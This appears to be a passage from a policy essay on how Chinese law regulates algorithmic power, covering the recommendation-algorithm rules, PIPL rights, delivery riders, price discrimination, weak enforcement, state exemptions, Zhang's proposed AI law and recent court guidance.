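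Victims still have to show that the algorithm caused their loss. The article on compensation for algorithmic error argues that the causal chain is often unclear or broken, and that a single error can harm more people than the company can afford to compensate. Insurance does not remove the need to prove causation, because an insurer pays only once somebody is liable. The article proposes a relief fund with looser rules on causation. The fund would pay victims sooner, but it would also spare careless companies the cost of their errors unless they had to contribute more than careful ones.

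Businesses have an easier time in court than individuals. The video company iQIYI sued ByteDance because Toutiao had recommended users' clips from iQIYI's drama *Story of Yanxi Palace*, and the court held ByteDance liable. A commentary translated by CSIS calls this China's first algorithm recommendation case. iQIYI owned an identifiable work and could point to the clips, whereas a rider who thinks a program has quietly lowered her ranking has nothing comparable to show a judge. *Mandating Proactive Algorithmic Accountability* (Dong 2026) finds that Chinese platform liability remains largely reactive even for illegal content.

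### What a rider or a shopper can demand

Suppose a rider's score falls after several late deliveries and the platform sends her fewer orders. She can first use the complaints channel that article 22 of the Recommendation Provisions requires. If she can show a major impact, she can then ask the platform for an explanation under article 24 of the PIPL. A suspended account should qualify and one lost order probably would not, but a slow decline in orders is hard to classify. If the platform refuses, she can sue under the PIPL.

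She can also refuse a decision made by software alone. The law does not specify what happens next, so the platform could presumably have an employee look at the score and confirm it. Article 24 does not entitle her to a longer deadline. Article 20 of the Provisions comes closer, because it requires platforms to protect workers' pay and rest and to improve the algorithms that set orders, hours and penalties. But it does not specify how long a delivery should take, and a claim for wages or injury would again raise the dispute over whether she is an employee.

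A shopper who finds that a friend paid less for the same hotel room can rely on a clearer rule, since article 24 of the PIPL and article 21 of the Provisions both prohibit unreasonable differences in price. But she would struggle to prove a violation. The platform can answer that the friend had a new-customer discount or booked when demand was lower, and only the platform has the data to check this. She can turn off personalised recommendations, but that won't necessarily change the price she pays. Deleting her labels may not help much either. According to the essay translated by CSIS, user labels are not the same as personal information, so it remains to be tested how the PIPL's right of deletion would apply to them.

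### Enforcement

The Recommendation Provisions' own penalties are weak and do not cover every article. According to the clause reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction. If the company does not comply, or the case is serious, they suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine, roughly $14,000, is trivial for a large platform.

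| Article | Requirement | Covered by this penalty clause? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Keep keywords for illegal or harmful content out of user labels | Yes |
| 12 | Make ranking rules easier to explain (encouraged only) | No |
| 14 | Do not manipulate rankings or trending lists | Yes |
| 16 | Tell users about the algorithm | Yes |
| 17 | Provide an off switch, label deletion and explanations | Yes |
| 20 | Protect workers' pay and rest | No |
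| 21 | Do not charge unreasonably different prices | No |
| 24 | File with the registry | Yes |
| 27 | Carry out a security assessment | No |

In cases involving riders and shoppers, regulators must therefore turn to other laws. Some are much tougher. The PIPL, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a year's turnover in serious cases. But responsibility is divided among the four agencies that signed the Provisions, which do not include the labour ministry, even though article 20 is about workers.

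The draft of article 10 also banned discriminatory or biased labels, but the final text dropped the ban. The CSIS essay supports the removal on the grounds that the wording was vague and hard to apply. That may be true, but the remaining rule covers vulgar and illegal content and does not protect a person whom the software has marked as willing to pay more.

Public evidence of enforcement in 2025 and 2026 consists mainly of campaigns and new standards, and there seems to be no published count of fines under the Provisions. Caixin's *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer* (2025) describes a phase with more emphasis on algorithm transparency and the balance of power between platforms, suppliers and users. A version of the story carried by Global Neighbours mentions a "Clean Algorithm" initiative by the CAC. In November 2025 the Internet Society of China, an industry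 body, issued a standard for managing platforms' recommendation algorithms. It took effect a month later, but such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

It is uncertain whether any of this has changed riders' work. Meituan replaced its exact delivery times with a time window after the 2020 exposé, before article 20 existed, so public anger prompted that change. In January 2025, almost three years after the article took effect, *Governing Algorithmic Chaos in Innovation and Regulation* (Deng, 2025) still described couriers, riders and drivers as "trapped in the algorithm".

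### Companies and the state

The rules restrict companies far more than the government or the party. The Recommendation Provisions apply to internet information services, so they do not cover software that a tax office or police department uses internally. The PIPL applies to state bodies, but its heavy fines do not. If an agency breaks the law, article 68 leaves it to a higher agency to order a correction and discipline those responsible.

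Even the right to explanation is weaker when the state makes the decision. Yang Xiaoqiang and Wang Sen (2023) argue that taxpayers can hardly use it directly against the tax authorities, because the two sides are not legal equals. Yang Jianxun (2026) proposes a stronger right in the public sphere for anyone whose basic rights an automated decision harms, even indirectly. A 2025 article on the right to refuse automated decisions proposes extending that right to government decisions. A citizen can still challenge an unlawful fine or quarantine order under ordinary administrative law, but has no registry entry to consult and no reliable right to learn how the software worked.

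In Henan, for example, the authorities in Zhengzhou found that 1,317 bank depositors had received red health codes, and the party's discipline inspectors punished five officials. Superiors held these officials accountable after a public outcry, not because the depositors had exercised a right. In The East is Read's *Zhao Hong on state overreach, women's rights, cyberviolence & more*, Zhao Hong, a public-law scholar at Peking University, cites the codes as an example of how state power has grown through crises.

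In one area, the Provisions increase official power. Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate trending lists, but one of the key requirements Sheehan lists is that companies build in manual intervention so that promoted topics follow "mainstream value orientations". Platforms thus lose some of their freedom to decide what people see, and the party gains influence over it. The CAC also learns a good deal about private algorithms from the registry, but the public has no comparable way to learn about the government's algorithms.

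Zhang's theory offers no reason to regulate the state less strictly than companies. Residents could not refuse a health code during the pandemic and had little chance of correcting it quickly, so the health code meets her conditions for algorithmic power more fully than any shopping app. By her own reasoning, Chinese law has limited only part of the power she describes. In *China Daily* in April 2026, Zhang defended China's "small, fast and targeted" way of making AI rules and suggested that effective governance may depend less on a unified grand design. That approach helps regulators keep up with new products, but the agencies that choose the targets also run their own algorithms and have little incentive to start with those.

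## How far the book shaped Chinese regulation

Chinese rules on algorithms now include several protections that Zhang argued for before they existed. That doesn't prove she caused them, because regulators could have taken the same ideas from foreign law, the news or other academics. A scholar influences a rule if the rule would have turned out differently without her. Nobody can rerun the drafting to find out, so the case for influence has to rest on four kinds of evidence:

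1. She published the idea before the regulator adopted it.
2. The rule uses her terms or distinctions, and these were not already common.
3. She helped to draft that rule, or advised the people who did.
4. No other source explains the provision better.

Sheehan's history of the rules on AI-generated media gives an idea of how strong such evidence can be. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, proposed replacing the word "deepfake" with the milder "deep synthesis", a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. In January 2022 the CAC published draft rules on "deep synthesis". Even with this evidence, Sheehan cannot tell whether Tencent lobbied for the term or officials picked it up on their own.

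### The Recommendation Provisions

TIME makes the boldest claim for Zhang, attributing much of China's progress in regulating AI to her influence. It cites her committee seats and her part in legislative consultations but doesn't connect her to any particular provision. One of the two achievements it lists, the Scholars' Draft, never became law.

Sheehan started from the finished rules and traced each requirement back to its origin. He does not mention Zhang, but this is only weak evidence against her influence, since he does not name the advisers he interviewed either. However, he finds other sources for most of the provisions that matter to her theory.

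The algorithm registry has at least three possible sources. Chinese agencies had long kept filing systems for many things, from construction projects to websites, and the CAC had set one up for blockchains in 2019. Liu Deliang had called for a registry of algorithms in 2016. During the CAC's consultations, an expert pointed to New York City's new directory of algorithms, which has similar public entries but covers algorithms used by city agencies rather than those of companies. Zhang's view of state power would have been a reason for China to list government algorithms as well.

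The worker protections came from journalists and sociologists. Advisers who worked on the drafting told Sheehan that the 2020 exposé on delivery riders, and the outcry over it, had prompted the protections. In July 2021 seven agencies told delivery platforms to set deadlines with a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. Sheehan is inconsistent about whether the CAC's August draft already contained the article on workers or the agency added it later, but the July guidance came first either way. The ban on using algorithms for unfair competition was added late, and he thinks the market regulator probably asked for it when it agreed to co-sign the rules.

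The duty to explain decisions that have a major impact on someone is the strongest case for Zhang's influence, since she had already written about explanation. However, the legislature passed the PIPL, which contains the same duty, a week before the CAC published its draft, so the CAC could have taken the duty from the statute. Zhang may have influenced the PIPL, but the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation is an obvious alternative source, since it already restricted automated decisions.

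The CAC's drafting process makes it hard to tell how much any one person shaped a rule. One of its bureaus leads the work and chooses whom to consult, often from the bureau head's existing network. Some experts only comment, some write commissioned reports, and a few draft passages themselves. The text then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, to other ministries, to the public, and to the ministries again, and a clause can change at any of these stages. The published rule lists the agencies that signed it, but not the bureau that led the drafting or who changed what. Some scholars advertise their role, but they have an incentive to exaggerate it.

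Zhang probably helped make explanation and platform accountability familiar ideas among Chinese lawyers, and she may have advised on the Provisions. But there is no good evidence that any article of the Provisions would read differently without her, and the case that the book influenced them is even weaker because of its date.

### The Scholars' Draft

Zhang's role in the Scholars' Draft is much clearer. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), proposed a complete statute of 96 articles. The drafters were six law professors from different universities and Cheng Ying, an engineer at a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They do not say who wrote which article, so the text shows what Zhang was willing to put her name to, but not necessarily what she would have written alone.

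| Chapter | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–13 | General principles |
| 2 | 14–31 | Development and promotion of the industry |
| 3 | 32–40 | Users' rights |
| 4 | 41–57 | Duties of developers and providers, including those of critical AI |
| 5 | 58–68 | Supervision |
| 6 | 69–77 | Special uses, such as government, courts, medicine and driving |
| 7 | 78–81 | International cooperation |
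| 8 | 82–93 | Liability and penalties |
| 9 | 94–96 | Definitions, exclusions and commencement |

The chapter on promoting industry is twice as long as the one on users' rights. Article 1 also lists innovation first among the law's purposes and the protection of individuals last.

Even so, the book's concern with power is easy to recognise in some articles. Article 35 would let people demand an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI, and have the provider decide again with a person involved. The PIPL does not spell out a right to a second decision. Article 35 also covers organisations, so a restaurant could use it against a platform that had seriously harmed its business by ranking it lower in the listings. Article 40 would require providers to give reasons when they refuse such a request and let people sue.

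Article 69 would let government bodies use an AI-based decision only as a reference for their own, and article 70 would set the same limit for courts. Under this rule, a health code could not have confined someone without an official's decision. But an official could still approve whatever the software recommended, and the article does not mention notice or a hearing, which concern lawyers who write about due process. An agency that broke the law would be ordered to correct its conduct, and its staff would face discipline.

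Under article 37, employers may not punish or dismiss workers based solely on AI, or use AI to extend working hours illegally. Employers must also explain their use of AI when they sign a labour contract. Many delivery riders have no such contract, and platforms often deny being their employer. The article could therefore offer riders less than the existing Recommendation Provisions, which protect workers whose orders an algorithm assigns. This gap is surprising because riders are the strongest example of algorithmic power. Article 35 provides a general right to stop using AI, but not where AI is part of a service's basic functions, as it is in dispatch.

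### Critical AI, liability and copyright

All developers and providers would have to assess the risks of a product before releasing it, keep the report for three years and report major incidents. Providers would also have to label content made with AI. Stricter duties would apply to "critical AI", which mainly covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large general models on which others build products) above certain levels of computing power, size and use. Companies in this category would have to register, set up a security unit, name a person in charge, prepare an emergency plan and assess risks every year. Officials could inspect and test their products at random.

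A statute cannot simply regulate whatever people "cannot in practice avoid". This category partly solves that problem, because officials would decide which systems were critical and notify the companies. But none of the criteria concerns whether people can leave or complain. A dispatch system might qualify if its deadlines endangered riders' lives, but might not if it only kept them poor.

Under the draft, existing agencies would continue to supervise their own fields, with a national mechanism to coordinate them, so riders and shoppers would not have a single regulator to complain to. The draft might limit the CAC, however, because Article 49 requires a licence only where a law or a State Council regulation calls for one. This would make it harder for the CAC to turn a filing system into a licensing system through departmental rules.

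A person harmed by ordinary AI would have to show that the provider had breached a duty, while a provider of critical AI would be liable unless it proved that it was not at fault. Reversing the burden of proof continues the book's concern with power, though the PIPL already reverses it for personal data. The maximum fine also matches the PIPL's. Companies with an effective compliance system could have their penalties reduced or waived if they cooperated.

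The draft favours industry most clearly in its copyright rules. Article 24 would let developers train models on other people's work without permission or payment if the use had a different purpose, did not unreasonably harm the owners and credited the source. Writers and artists could not refuse this, so the article arguably adds to the power of AI companies. Article 36 would protect AI-generated works according to how much the user contributed. The draft also excludes free and open-source AI altogether.

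The drafters presented this balance as a strength. Cheng Ying told the state-run Global Times in March 2024 that the EU regulates AI comprehensively and strictly, whereas the Chinese proposal concentrates on critical AI and addresses the industry's practical difficulties. Constraining power is still one of the draft's aims, but the draft is no longer organised around it.

### Rival proposals

The Scholars' Draft is easy to confuse with the *Model AI Law*, a separate proposal from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The two groups were in contact, and Zhou Hui of the Academy joined Zhang and most of her co-drafters in a journal symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"). The journal's editors listed the two texts separately and wrote that most scholars now favoured faster legislation but disagreed about its goals, structure and rules.

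A later competing proposal came from Zhejiang University in October 2026. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), scholars said that it protects users and responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. Global Times reported that two or three proposals from scholars usually precede an important Chinese law. If an AI law passes, a clause that appears in several proposals will be weak evidence that any one of them influenced the law.

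### Zhang on generative AI

Zhang has been closer to the drafting of some later rules. In March 2025 the CAC issued rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect that September. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* explains that these implement duties already in the rules on recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports Zhang's account of the issues that drafters of the accompanying standard had weighed, particularly how platforms should handle unlabelled content uploaded by users. Her account suggests that she took part in the drafting or knew people who did.

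In an article that Geopolitechs translated, Zhang explained how the labeling system works. A visible label shows that AI generated the content, and a hidden one in the file's metadata records which service produced it. Platforms check the metadata and add a warning, app stores check that apps comply, and users must declare AI-generated content when they post it.

The labelling rules and article 48 of the Scholars' Draft, which had proposed visible and hidden labels a year earlier, probably both drew on the deep synthesis rules of 2022. Those rules already required a digital watermark in all deep synthesis content and a conspicuous label where it might mislead the public. Zhang's reasons for supporting labels also have little to do with the book. She wanted to reduce false information and help regulators trace content, and her article did not discuss the power that tracing gives the state.

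She still takes up the older theme, however. In The Paper's *法律如何回应人工智能时代的责任追问？* (2026) ("How should law answer questions of responsibility in the age of AI?"), she told an interviewer that opaque software had partly replaced due process in managing workers, who are subject to algorithmic decisions they cannot appeal. She wants regulators to give priority to dispatch algorithms, independent bodies to test them, and the labour authorities to join in supervision.

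In the same interview she discussed a man who sued after a chatbot gave him wrong information about university admissions and promised to compensate him. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, which had taken reasonable care. Zhang responded that the law should recognise "data and information harm" and develop standard sums of compensation for it. The term covers non-material harm from, for example, false output, discrimination or misuse of personal data. For AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, she would first ask whether the agent stayed within what the user had authorised. If it did not, she thought courts should also examine the conduct of the developer and the platform, such as whether they had required a second confirmation for risky actions.

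### The missing AI law

China still had no national AI law in early November 2026, Caixin reported. The State Council had listed one in its legislative plan in 2023. In its 2026 plan, it called for faster work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. In its own plan, published the same day in May, the legislature only told the relevant bodies to research and draft the law, with review to follow if circumstances allowed. On November 3 an official of the national planning commission promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law. Three days later the legislature's Standing Committee adopted several laws, including ones on Antarctica and water. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among them.

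Meanwhile, China continues to regulate AI piece by piece. Regulators issued measures on human-like AI services in April 2026. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) describes a draft revision of the road traffic law that has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the official weekly Liaowang, presents local AI legislation as a trial run for future national rules.

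Many Chinese scholars accept this approach. Zhong (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, reports a rough consensus against trying to pass one all-embracing law in a single step, and Zhang told The Paper that AI legislation is a system of laws. Scholars disagree mainly about the order of legislation. Zhang wants a high-ranking statute to settle the basic principles now and leave particular technologies and uses to later rules. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily in July 2026 that separate rules should come first and a unified law once conditions are ripe, because a law that tried to cover everything would be vague. Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("Basic questions of AI legislation"), also thinks it is too early for a unified law, partly because it would need to be new and systematic enough to justify passing it. Zhi's worry about vagueness applies to Zhang's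 plan too, but separate departmental rules, though they can be precise, cannot create new rights against the state, the area where Chinese law does least about algorithmic power.

The courts have filled some of the gap. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. Cheng Zijiao (2026), in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, explains that a provider must act once a rights holder notifies it of infringing output, and that developers who share code for free and disclose its risks may escape liability. Both rules resemble the Scholars' Draft, but such notice rules were already common in Chinese internet law, and the court's open-source exemption is narrower than the draft's.

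The guidance also says that if a company withholds evidence without good reason, judges may accept the other side's account of what it would show. This could help a shopper who suspects that she paid more than other customers. Zhang had recommended a similar use of evidence rules in workers' cases in an interview with The Paper. But the interview appeared less than six weeks before the guidance, and Chinese courts already had such rules in ordinary civil procedure.
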